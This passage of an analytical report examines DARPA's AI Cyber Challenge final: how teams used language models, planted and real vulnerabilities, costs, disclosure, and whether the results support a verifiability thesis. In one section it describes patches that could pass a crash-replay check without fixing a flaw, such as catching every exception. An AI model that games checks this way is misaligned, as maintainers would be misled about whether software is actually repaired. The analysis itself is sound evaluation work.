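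The evidence suggests that conventional fuzzing could find about half the planted flaws, mostly in C, and that language models probably account for much of what the systems found beyond that. We don't know how much each would have contributed without the other.

### Off-the-shelf models and one trained model

The teams paid commercial providers for access to almost all their language models and used them as supplied. About 94% of their model spending in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of the rest went to Google. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams fine-tuned open models (trained them further), but only Team Atlanta deployed a fine-tuned model.

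That model chose which pieces of code to show the model that wrote the patches. Team Atlanta had noticed the need for this after the semifinal, when it asked Aider 20 times to repair a flaw in Nginx. Only 5 of the 20 patched programs compiled when Aider lacked the definitions of two data structures, but 18 did when it had them.

The team trained a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to request definitions like these. Each training attempt had four rounds, in which the model named pieces of code and software fetched them. GPT-4.1 then wrote a patch from the collected code. The small model received one reward for formatting its requests correctly and another that depended on whether the patch compiled, kept the program working and removed the vulnerability. It made 12 attempts at a time, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices from attempts that scored above the group's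 average.

This tests the training claim on a very small scale. The reward came from much the same checks that later tested the patches. On several vulnerabilities, rewards rose in sudden steps, as if the model had learned to request one crucial definition, but on others they stayed at zero for long stretches. Kim and colleagues say that training improved the model's choices overall, but that learning from a new vulnerability could erase what it had learned from earlier ones.

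The team trained on only seven vulnerabilities, all in C, so the experiment is too small to support the training claim in general. The published results from the final do not separate the model's contribution from that of the rest of the patching system.

The competition does not test the training claim for the commercial models. Their developers may have trained them on programming tasks with automatic checks, and that training may be why they were useful, but no team compared a model trained this way with an otherwise identical one that was not. The competition does show systems using checks to filter and improve the output of finished models, which is the use Heelan's argument depends on.

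### Failures that cost points

Team Atlanta, which won the competition, said afterward that its greatest challenge was balancing new ideas with stability. Several competitors lost far more to breakdowns than to any single missed vulnerability.

Wireshark may have been the most damaging challenge, though it looked ordinary. Each of its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes once built, so together they needed nearly one terabyte. Zhang and colleagues think this probably filled the disks of both Buttercup and RoboDuck and helped to stop them. During the third phase, RoboDuck was also still making language-model requests about challenges from the first, which suggests it had not cleaned up after finished work. Neither explanation is certain, because the teams chose which records to send to the organisers.

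Lacrosse's scheduling machine ran out of memory and failed. Shellphish misconfigured its language-model budget, which may partly explain why it spent only $2,900 of its $50,000. Teams could hardly do without budget controls, because a system without them can spend over $1,000 an hour on models, as *OSS-CRS* notes.

Smaller mismatches in the checking software also caused misses. PDFBox came with its own copy of Jazzer, which replaced the version that some systems had prepared. One version of libavif started its fuzzer in an unfamiliar way, so some systems failed before testing any inputs. The teams used language models to repair other people's programs, but no team tried using them to diagnose and repair such problems in its own checking process.

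A missed flaw is therefore weak evidence that a system lacked the ability to find or repair it. In the laboratory, Claude Code or MultiRetrieval repaired nine planted flaws that none of the finalists' systems patched in the final. MultiRetrieval could repair one of these, a flaw in Wireshark, but Atlantis allowed only 30 minutes for each vulnerability, and building Wireshark left the agent too little time to finish.

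## The planted vulnerabilities and how many were found

The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), by DARPA's corrected count. The organisers chose these flaws and wrote most of them, so the rates depend on what they decided to plant.

### The choice of software

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers began with a list of open-source projects that matter to critical infrastructure or health care. The scored tasks used 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest was libexif, with 16,000 lines of code.

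More than half of the planted flaws were in four projects: 12 in Wireshark, nine in PDFBox, seven in Apache POI and six in curl, a tool for transferring data over networks. Seven projects had none, including the encryption library OpenSSL and two programs for medical images, dcm4che and Dicoogle. Because so few projects held so many of the flaws, one technical fault could greatly change a team's results. For example, Team Atlanta's system failed on every POI task, so it could not find seven of the 23 Java flaws.

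DARPA says the systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code. That figure must include the same code several times, because the 24 projects have only about 9.6 million lines in total, excluding comments and blank lines. Wireshark alone supplied seven tasks, each with 4.9 million lines.

### Who wrote the flaws, and how realistic they were

Experts wrote the planted flaws by hand, according to *PatchIsland*. Zhang and colleagues add that most were new but inspired by past vulnerabilities. Reintroducing old vulnerabilities would have been simpler, but a language model might have memorised them from its training data. The organisers also used a few real flaws, which they had found while preparing the tasks or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings. DARPA's total of 63 "synthetic" vulnerabilities seems to include these real flaws.

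Most of the 40 C flaws made a program read or write outside a buffer. About half of the 23 Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and most of the others let an input determine a file path, a command or a network address. Some closely followed real, earlier vulnerabilities. For example, the flaw in the Java logging library Log4j belongs to the same class as Log4Shell, the vulnerability that caused an emergency across the software industry in 2021.

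Other planted flaws were more contrived. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg, examines the ones planted in curl. The organisers had added three invented network protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl", and each contained a crude null-pointer error, which crashes the program by making it use memory address zero. They also made curl copy a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking the reply's length. Stenberg found all of curl's planted flaws fairly straightforward and thought future competitions should make them harder, though he had not looked closely at the other projects.

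But Stenberg read the faulty lines after the organisers had pointed them out. A system also had to build an input that reached them, and no finalist's system did this for two of the three null-pointer errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that these inputs had to pass through cryptographic steps, such as AES encryption, and that language models kept getting the calculations wrong. The crash test worked as well for these two flaws as for any other, so the difficulty did not come from checking the answers.

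A few of the planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests. One was in systemd, as part of a full-scan task, in which the competing systems were not told which code the organisers had changed. DARPA's rules forbade teams from comparing the code with the public version or looking for signs of the organisers' authorship. But a language model that had learned systemd's source code in training could still pick out an unfamiliar passage. It is unclear how often this helped.

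### Admission to the test set

The organisers wrote their own proofs and patches for the planted flaws. Each proof showed that an input could trigger the flaw through a harness, and each patch showed that the flaw could be fixed. From January to March 2025 they ran several internal rounds to look for problems, and they could also test the process with the teams' systems in the three exhibition rounds.

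This procedure allowed only flaws that the crash test could detect. Organisers could not have planted a missing permission check, for example, because they would have had no crashing input to prove it was there. The 86% discovery rate therefore doesn't measure how well AI systems find such flaws.

Some of the flaws were also deliberately easy to find. According to the organisers' notes, the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev were there to test patching and the handling of duplicates, and an ordinary fuzzer could find them. The 86% discovery rate is therefore not a rate for difficult flaws alone.

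### Why DARPA's percentages changed

When Carney announced the results in August 2025, his slides gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70, with 77% found and 61% patched. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* repeated these figures, and a DARPA podcast also uses the total of 70. DARPA later added a note to its announcement revising the total to 63 after a further review. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the rates rose to 86% and 68%.

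DARPA does not explain what happened to the other seven vulnerabilities. One likely explanation is that they belonged to the five projects without a harness. Carney's slides give the total of 70 alongside 53 challenges in 28 repositories, whereas Zhang and colleagues list 63 vulnerabilities in 48 challenges from 24 repositories. The five projects without a harness account for the five extra challenges, and for only four extra repositories because one of them was a second OpenSSL task. If the seven vulnerabilities were in those projects, leaving them out makes sense, because no system could have proved them under the rules. But the organisers settled the list of vulnerabilities only after the round, partly by grouping crashes, so they may instead have merged some entries.

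The better total to use is 63, because it is DARPA's own correction and Zhang and colleagues, who include staff of the organising company Kudu Dynamics, list the flaws individually. DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". That figure is the share of all planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the 54 that their systems found.

### What the systems missed

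The systems never found nine of the planted flaws, and they found another 11 but never successfully patched them. Zhang and colleagues' laboratory fuzzer could find two of the nine. The other seven include the two cryptographic flaws in curl. Six planted flaws, all timeouts or memory failures, were reachable through a single PDFBox harness, and the systems found few of them.

The published counts suggest that the finalists' systems found a noticeably larger share of the C flaws than of the Java flaws, although DARPA says that the success rates for the two languages were similar in the final. The systems found 54 flaws in total. Of these, 22 were flaws that the laboratory fuzzer had missed (eight in C and 14 in Java), so the other 32 must have been among the 34 that the fuzzer had found (30 in C and four in Java). The systems therefore found 36 to 38 of the 40 C flaws (at least 90%) and 16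 to 18 of the 23 Java flaws (at most 78%).

### Results and spending of each system

The pooled totals count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so someone using only one of these systems would find fewer flaws. The next table shows how many accurate proofs and patches each team submitted, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' submission counts and accuracy rates. It also shows the spending for each system during the final.

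| Team | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches | Cloud computing | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | $7,100 | $600 |

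The figures for second place match the 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches that Trail of Bits itself reported. These counts include real vulnerabilities as well as planted ones, so Team Atlanta's 43 proofs mean that the best single system found at most 68% of the planted flaws. The true share is probably lower, because Team Atlanta also found more real vulnerabilities than any other team. The patch counts are harder to convert into a share of planted flaws repaired, since one patch could repair several. If each of Team Atlanta's 31 patches had repaired one planted flaw, the team would have repaired 49% of them.

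Pooling helped because the systems had different strengths and failed in different ways. 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but got only three accurate patches, mostly because of the bug in its submission software. A pooled rate doesn't show failures like this one if another team's system worked. It is a fair estimate of what several systems could do if run side by side.

### The price of a result

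DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 "per competition task". That can't be right in the ordinary sense of "task". Carney's slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Divided among seven systems and 53 challenges, the total comes to nearly $1,000 per system for each challenge.

The slides instead call the $152 the cost per "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. That doesn't fully explain the figure either, because $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, and Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 accurate submissions of all four kinds. Perhaps DARPA counted duplicates, in which case Lacrosse's 1,200 or more proofs of a single flaw would make up about half the total. The average may also leave out some of the computing costs.

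The seven systems together spent about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures are high partly because several systems searched for the same flaws, and they don't count the real vulnerabilities the systems found with the same money. Total spending per accurate patch was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. Theori's low figure fits its award for spending the least per vulnerability patched.

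DARPA compares its $152 figure with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. A bounty normally pays for one distinct, confirmed flaw, so the systems' cost figures in the thousands are the fairer comparison. By those figures, the systems cost less than the larger bounties but more than the smaller ones.

These are all running costs. They exclude the $2 million each finalist received to develop its system, the $100,000 allowance for cloud computing during development, the organisers' work on harnesses and tests, and the time a maintainer would need to review the patches.

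The seven teams in the final together spent about 38% of the money available to them, and five of them spent less than a quarter of their language-model budget. A larger budget would probably not have helped those five much unless their systems had also been able to use it.

### How long patches took

The systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, according to DARPA. The announcement does not say whether the clock started when the task arrived or when the system found the flaw. In the podcast, Kathleen Fisher of DARPA seems to include the time spent finding the flaw.

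An average over submitted patches leaves out every flaw that received no patch. A system that repaired the easy flaws in ten minutes and never repaired the hard ones would average ten minutes. The average also counts time only up to submission, before any human review. It shows that the systems could produce patches quickly, but not how long a maintainer would wait for a repair they could trust.

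### Comparing 2024 with 2025

DARPA cites the rise in the rates of finding and patching flaws since the semifinal as a sign of how far the technology advanced. DARPA (2024) reported that the semifinal systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. Carney's slides give the total number planted in that round as 59.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 entered | 7 |
| Projects | 5 | 24 in scored tasks |
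| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| A proof had to name | The sanitizer and the commit | The harness and build settings |
| A patch needed the team's own proof | Yes | No |

Many things besides the AI changed in that year. Tika was the only semifinal project with scored tasks in the final, and the Linux kernel was among those that no longer had any. The final used the standard OSS-Fuzz format, for which good tools already existed. Almost half of its planted flaws were in delta-scan tasks, where the systems were given the relevant code change.

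The teams also had far more resources in the final. They set up their own machines, whereas in the semifinal their systems had to run inside a tightly restricted environment that the organisers controlled. Each team had a model budget of $50,000, compared with the $5,000 in model credits that DARPA lists for the semifinal. The finalists also had another year to work and three full rehearsals, which exposed faults that would otherwise have lost them points.

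The language models improved as well. Several of the models the finalists used most, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, did not exist at the time of the semifinal. But GPT-4o, which predates the semifinal, was still among the three most-used models for both Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain.

The two discovery rates are hardly comparable. In the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer found 54% of the final's planted flaws without any language model, while all the AI systems in the semifinal together found only 37% of that round's flaws. The researchers made the fuzzer's task easier by running it only on the right harnesses, but even so, the final's flaws must have been easier to find, or its conditions much better for automatic tools, or both.

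Some changes made the final harder. A patch had to stop every team's proofs of a flaw, while in the semifinal it had to stop only one. The final's totals also combine results from only seven systems, while the semifinal's came from a field of 42, and a larger group has more chances to find each flaw. The finalists had presumably improved a good deal since the semifinal. According to AIxCC's results page, a team in that round had to find more than one vulnerability, in more than one class, to place in the top seven. The published results don't show how much of the finalists' improvement came from the models.

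The fall in patching time from two hours to 45 minutes has a similar problem. The final's scoring gave teams a new reason to submit early, so the time could have fallen even if their systems worked no faster.

### Later runs on the same flaws

Repeating the same tasks with newer models avoids many of these difficulties. Other researchers can now do this because AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the challenges, the scoring software and CRUMBS, a benchmark for language models.

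The most useful rerun so far is Team Atlanta's 2026 patching experiment, in which the best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 in the earlier test of Claude Code. Both experiments used the same flaws and had experts judge the patches, so better models probably explain much of the gain. They may not explain all of it, because the agent software also changed and the experiments allowed different numbers of attempts.

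One off-the-shelf agent in 2026 thus repaired slightly more flaws than all seven finalists' systems together had patched in 2025. But the agent had a much easier job, because it received a crashing input for every flaw, including the nine that no finalist had found, and did not have to manage dozens of tasks at once. The total also understates the strength of the finalists' systems, which patched 16 flaws that neither of the two agents in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment could repair.

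Two other evaluations use a larger set of 92 vulnerabilities from the competition. *Prism* (2026) describes a system in which several teams of agents work on a repair, and reports that it fixed 77 of the 92 (84%). On 21 flaws where the code that needed changing did not appear in the crash report, it fixed 13 (62%). The set must include flaws outside the final's 63, so the result can't be compared directly with Team Atlanta's.

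*PatchIsland*, which describes the patching part of Atlantis, reports 84 repairs out of 92 (91%) in an internal evaluation, but 31 out of 43 (72%) in the final. The system was under more strain in the final, and its patches had to pass checks that the team could not run. The checks may explain more of the drop, since Atlantis had submitted plausible patches for 42 apparent vulnerabilities. Laboratory results on the competition's flaws may therefore overstate how well the same system would do under the organisers' checks.

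These later experiments all test repair, and none repeats the search for the planted flaws. Stenberg suspected in October 2025 that many current tools could find the flaws planted in curl, but he did not run the tools.

Reruns also become less reliable as the challenges get older. The organisers wrote new flaws so that no model could have seen them in training, then published the challenges for others to use. A model trained after that may have seen the faulty code, the organisers' explanation of it and several working patches. Better results on these 63 flaws could come partly from memory, and researchers would need newly written flaws to check.

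## The real vulnerabilities found

The organisers planted flaws in working software that already had others, and in both rounds the systems also found some of the existing flaws. Nobody had chosen these to suit the contest, and maintainers with no stake in the scores could judge whether they mattered.

### A missing value in SQLite

The best-documented real vulnerability is a flaw in the SQLite database that Atlantis found in the semifinal. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* traces the flaw from the input that triggered it to the fix.

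SQLite can index text for searching, and its trigram option does so by splitting the text into overlapping runs of three characters. Users adjust the option with pairs of names and values, such as `case_sensitive 1`. This command gives a name without a value:

```sql
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
```

SQLite reads the list of settings two entries at a time, a name and then the entry after it. Here nothing follows the name, so SQLite reads one place past the end of the list. It has reserved more memory than the list needs and filled the spare part with zeros. It therefore reads a zero, treats it as the value's address, and crashes when it tries to read from there.

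The crash happens because the code never checks whether the settings come in pairs, so it can read past the end of the list. AddressSanitizer doesn't catch that read because it stays inside the reserved block, where there is no redzone. It reports an error only when the code later uses address zero.

Patches for this flaw can go wrong in the same way as patches for the planted ones. When Team Atlanta gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the crash log and the faulty function, the model added a check for a zero address, which stops the crash but still lets SQLite read past the end of the list. Atlantis's patch checks that another entry exists before reading it, and returns an error if there is none. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to write, build and test the patch.

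SQLite's developers committed their fix on 6 August 2024. They made the loop stop one entry earlier and report an error if an entry was left over. They also changed two similar functions, which was unnecessary because both already rejected an odd number of entries. Later they undid those two changes and gave the trigram code the same odd-number test. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, a message to a security mailing list, Wheeler (2024) confirms that SQLite received the report through its usual process and fixed the flaw.

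The flaw was probably minor. An attacker must already be able to send SQLite commands to trigger it, and the result is a crash. Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might call it trivial. It earned no points because the semifinal rewarded only planted flaws. However, Google Project Zero (2024) credits it with inspiring the tests in which Google's own AI agent found an exploitable flaw in SQLite.

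### Three counts for the final

Real flaws earned points in the final. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 18 of them, and that every team had found at least one. Two later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues, using the competition's database, list 25 across ten projects. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that handled the reports to maintainers, published the other count in May 2026. Its account, Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, gives 27 candidate issues.

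| Count | Real flaws | In C | In Java | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Woeste | 27 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

None of the three explains the differences. Some may come from how the organisers grouped the crashes. Nine of the 25 flaws were in PDFBox, and several of those share the description "stack overflow", so grouping them differently could easily change the total. The count of 25 is the most useful because it is itemised, but the items are distinct failures that maintainers had not necessarily accepted as vulnerabilities.

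All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java. CyberScoop reports that they repaired 11 of the 12 Java flaws, and that none of the six C flaws were repaired. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a copy of the organisers' slides, adds that three of the 11 patches came without a proof of vulnerability. Presumably another team had proved those flaws existed.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, the systems patched 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. Real flaws may be harder to repair, but the sample is small and the two groups contain different kinds of flaws.

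### How serious the flaws were

Buffer errors were rarer among the real C flaws than among the planted ones. Only two of the ten real flaws are described as a "buffer overflow", one in curl and one in Wireshark. Four were sums too large for the computer to store, which may have no visible effect in an ordinary build. The other four were a memory leak, a segmentation fault (a memory access that the operating system forbids) and two cases in which the program stopped itself by design.

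Most of the Java flaws could make a program run out of memory or stack space, which it uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. As with the planted flaws of this kind, their severity depends on where the software runs.

These descriptions come from the crash reports and are not severity ratings. A buffer overflow might be harmless, and a segmentation fault might be exploitable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out further details because some of the flaws might still be unpatched, and Woeste gives no severities either, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

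It is also unclear how many were zero-days, meaning flaws the maintainers did not know about. In a DARPA podcast, Kathleen Fisher describes all 18 in the first count as zero-days, and Zhang and colleagues use the same term for their 25. But according to DARPA's announcement, maintainers found and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. Woeste adds that OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 issues, which the project had not yet fixed. Most of the flaws may well have been new to their maintainers, but nobody has published a count.

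### From a crash to a maintainer

Open-source maintainers already receive many poor reports, so the organisers had people check the findings before reporting them. Kudu Dynamics, the organising company, worked with the teams and OSTIF on the disclosures. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a firm experienced in fuzzing open-source software, to reproduce each crash and report the confirmed ones to the projects. Some reports included a patch written by one of the competing systems.

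Ada Logics reproduced all 27 issues after several rounds of testing, but some of them weren't security problems. The clearest case is Apache POI. In its threat model, the document that sets out which dangers it guards against, the project tells users to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". A program that uses POI is supposed to catch the exception and carry on, so a file that only causes an exception doesn't count as an attack.

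Woeste doesn't say how many findings were ruled out in this way. The affected projects Woeste lists are curl, shadowsocks-libev, little-cms, Mongoose, HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization, which account for only ten of Zhang and colleagues' 25 flaws. The other 15 were in PDFBox, POI, Wireshark and systemd. If Woeste lists only the projects where a finding survived triage, more than half of the 25 may have been ruled out, though the list could be incomplete for some other reason.

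Other issues had disappeared by the time Ada Logics tested them, because the projects had changed the code. The teams had sent the projects harnesses before triage was complete, and Woeste thinks the code probably changed because fuzzing with those harnesses found the same bugs. If so, conventional fuzzing could find at least some of the real flaws once a harness existed, so those flaws are poor evidence of what language models contributed.

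The process was also slow. In October 2025, more than two months after the final, Daniel Stenberg wrote in *AIxCC curl details* that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl.

### What the real flaws add

The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, so they were not limited to the sort of mistake that a contest organiser invents. No one planted the SQLite flaw, and Atlantis found it without knowing in advance that SQLite would be in the contest.

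The real vulnerabilities also provide the only test of the crash check by people outside the competition. The organisers decided what counted as a vulnerability and whether a system had found one when the flaws were planted, but maintainers could disagree about the real ones. As expected from the way the check works, it was very reliable at establishing that a program fails and less reliable at establishing that the failure matters. To address this, Woeste suggests having the systems read a project's documentation to learn which bugs the project accepts as security problems. That would replace part of an automatic check with a judgement about what the documentation means.

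The real flaws otherwise don't test the systems any more broadly than the planted ones do, because the systems found them through the same harnesses, with the same sanitizers and time limits.

### The missing denominator

A discovery rate is the number of flaws found divided by the number present, and for real flaws only the number found is known. The systems found most of the real flaws that the harnesses could reach if the software contained 30 of them, but only 5% if it contained 500.

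Some tasks in the final had no planted flaws and tested only whether the systems would find real ones. One was a curl task listed with "0 vulnerabilities", and Stenberg wondered whether it was a trick question. Zhang and colleagues count eight such tasks, although their list of challenges shows 12. These tasks included full scans of OpenSSL and nDPI, and a change to Mongoose of more than a million lines.

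In these 12 tasks the systems found two real flaws, one in HertzBeat and one in healthcare-data-harmonization. The other 23 real flaws were in tasks that also contained planted flaws. The lack of findings in the remaining ten tasks shows neither that the systems failed nor that the software was sound. For example, OpenSSL may have had no flaw that its 30 harnesses could reach, or all seven systems may have missed one.

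Comparing the flaws each team found could give a rough estimate of how many exist. For example, if two systems each find ten real flaws and five are the same, the second system has found half of the first one's flaws. If it finds about half of all flaws, there are about 20. But this works only if the two searches are independent. The finalists' systems shared harnesses and mostly ran similar fuzzers, so they would tend to find the same easy flaws, and the estimate would be too low.

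Reports from other tools don't supply the missing number either. Stenberg mentions that one company's AI tool listed more than 600 potential issues in curl, while Zhang and colleagues list three real curl flaws. But the 600 include false alarms and bugs that don't affect security, and a harness might not reach the rest.

### After the competition

The extra $1.4 million in prizes gave the finalists a reason to keep looking for vulnerabilities. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each team could earn up to $200,000, and no more than $10,000 per project, and DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. By the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid them $830,000.

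Woeste's account gives results for three teams and includes the maintainers' responses for two of them. Fuzzing Brain found flaws in projects including the printing system CUPS and the reverse-engineering tool Ghidra. Team Atlanta found flaws in projects including the programming language PHP and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in or around the Linux kernel and ten in other software.

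| Team | Found | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

These totals can't be added to DARPA's 83, because some of the same flaws may be in both.

Maintainers had confirmed 69% of Fuzzing Brain's finds and 68% of Team Atlanta's. These confirmed finds are better evidence than the competition's count of real flaws, because someone responsible for the software had agreed that something was wrong. The true share of valid reports could be much higher, because the totals do not separate reports that maintainers rejected from those still waiting for an answer. The rates also cover only projects that the teams chose to examine, and they do not measure how many flaws the systems missed.

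The systems needed much work before they were useful outside the contest. They were built to send data to a scoring server, but maintainers needed reports they could read. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single developer needs a cheap system that runs on one computer. Someone also has to supply the harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests require systems to write their own.

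Team Atlanta's OSS-CRS, the platform for running competition systems outside the competition, is meant to address some of these problems. It gives different systems a common way to connect to a project, so a maintainer can run several together. Team Atlanta used it to find the 25 flaws in the table. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced that it had accepted OSS-CRS into its Sandbox, a programme for early-stage projects, in the second quarter of 2026. FuzzingBrain has also moved to the foundation. OpenSSF plans to have people help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

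Theori sells a system called Xint, which has found flaws in the databases PostgreSQL and MariaDB and in the core of Apple's operating systems. But Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, the organisations DARPA most wanted to help. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some firms were content with their own security staff, while others were interested but could not get permission.

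Michael Brown, an engineer at Trail of Bits, says the company has had more success with medical devices, where its partnership with the US health department has fixed many vulnerabilities. Buttercup could not do this work because the software in such devices is usually available only as binary code, the machine instructions produced by compiling a program. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system.

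## Whether the results confirm the thesis or assume it

The organisers chose the competition's scored tasks so that a computer could check the answers. Anyone who cites the results as evidence for the verifiability thesis may therefore be mistaking a condition of the contest for a finding. How much this matters depends on which version they mean: that a good check is enough for AI to master a solvable task soon (sufficiency), that AI masters checkable tasks first (ordering), or that checks speed up progress because developers train models against them (training).

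### The circularity objection

Testing whether checkability affects success requires comparing tasks that differ in checkability, and the scored tasks in the final hardly did. Every flaw that counted had to cause a crash through a harness. Even for the task of judging static-analysis reports, DARPA promised in its rules that every correct report would describe such a crash. The rules allowed for tasks without harnesses only as unscored research, with no budget of their own.

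Testing the ordering claim requires success rates for both checkable and uncheckable tasks, and the competition measured only the first. The systems found 86% of the planted flaws. The ordering claim would be right about this kind of work if they would have found, say, 40% of equally difficult flaws that no detector can report, and wrong if they would have found 95%, but the 86% figure is compatible with either.

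The organisers also used much the same checks to define success. A discovery counted because it caused a crash, and the systems kept producing inputs until one did. This is harmless if the aim is to find crashes, but it becomes a problem when people describe the result as skill at securing software, because the check covers only part of that job. Team Atlanta gives two examples of changes that could stop a proof from working without repairing the flaw: recompiling a C program to use memory protections built into ARM processors, and wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every exception. If replaying the proof were the only test, a system that relied on such tricks would look as good as one that wrote real repairs.

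Experts can review patches, and maintainers can decide whether a crash matters. These judgements can avoid the circularity because they don't rely on the automatic verdict. But neither adds uncheckable tasks to the comparison, so the problem for the ordering claim remains.

### The systems could have failed

The choice of tasks is much less of a problem for the sufficiency claim, because that claim concerns only checkable tasks. A contest made up of such tasks is therefore a good place to look for a counterexample.

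The final might well have produced evidence against the sufficiency claim. In the semifinal, the systems missed 37 of the 59 planted flaws even though a crash test was available. If the final had gone the same way, after another year of work and with a budget of $135,000 per team, the claim would have been harder to defend.

Defenders of the thesis also could not easily have blamed failures on unsolvable tasks, because the organisers wrote a proof and a patch for the flaws they planted and so knew that solutions existed. Writing a proof is much easier for someone who knows where the flaw is, but the thesis requires only that the task be solvable.

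### How much a success should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move a belief, given how likely that result was if the belief is true and if it is false. Suppose someone gives the sufficiency claim a probability of 0.5 before the final, and thinks the systems will succeed with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

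Belief after success = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

Belief after failure = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

Success raises the belief by about 0.06, while failure would have lowered it by 0.25. An expected result changes a belief less than a surprising one, and this person expected success whether or not the thesis was true, with an overall probability of 0.8.

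The answer depends heavily on how likely success would have been if the claim were false. The next table varies that probability and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

| Chance of success if the claim is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Three facts support a high estimate of this number. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in the laboratory, and every finalist's system included a fuzzer, so the systems would have found many flaws even without their language models. The organisers also made some flaws easy on purpose. And the models had probably learned about common types of vulnerability from their training data, which would have helped them with or without a check.

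The threshold for success also matters. If success means finding at least half of the planted flaws, the semifinal failed at 37% and the final succeeded at 86%. With the original numbers, and treating the two rounds as independent, belief in the thesis falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the semifinal and recovers only to 0.30 after the final. Citing only the final therefore omits the semifinal, which is the more informative result.

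A defender can reply, and it seems fair, that the claim is about what AI will *soon* master and that a year later still counts as soon. But a defender who would have said the same after a second failure is treating failure as about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If the chance of success is 0.7 either way, neither success nor failure should change anyone's confidence in the claim.

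It would also be wrong to count the 54 discoveries as 54 separate successes. They were far from independent, because the systems used many of the same models, fuzzers and harnesses and would tend to succeed or fail together. The miscount would matter, because with these numbers even nine independent successes would raise belief from 0.5 to about 0.9.

The headline result is almost no evidence for the ordering claim, because AI's skill at uncheckable tasks has little bearing on how many checkable flaws it finds. If the systems had a 0.8 chance of success whether or not the claim is true, someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 before seeing them succeed should still give it 0.5 afterward.

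### The Cyber Grand Challenge had automatic checks in 2016

The checks in DARPA's earlier contest for autonomous hacking systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, were in some ways better than AIxCC's. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the contest's scoring, explain in *House Rules* that they ruled out "expert judgment" of any kind, partly because there would be too many submissions to score by hand.

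In the qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to analyse 131 purpose-built programs, supplied as binary code. For each program, it could submit an input that caused a crash and a replacement program without the flaw. The organisers tested the replacement against attacks from the program's author and the other competitors.

The organisers also tested whether the replacement still worked. Each program's author had to supply software that could generate thousands of functionality tests and judge the program's answers. As Price and colleagues point out, this amounted to a specification that a computer could check. Most real open-source projects have nothing so complete. The organisers then measured how much the replacement increased memory use, processing time and file size.

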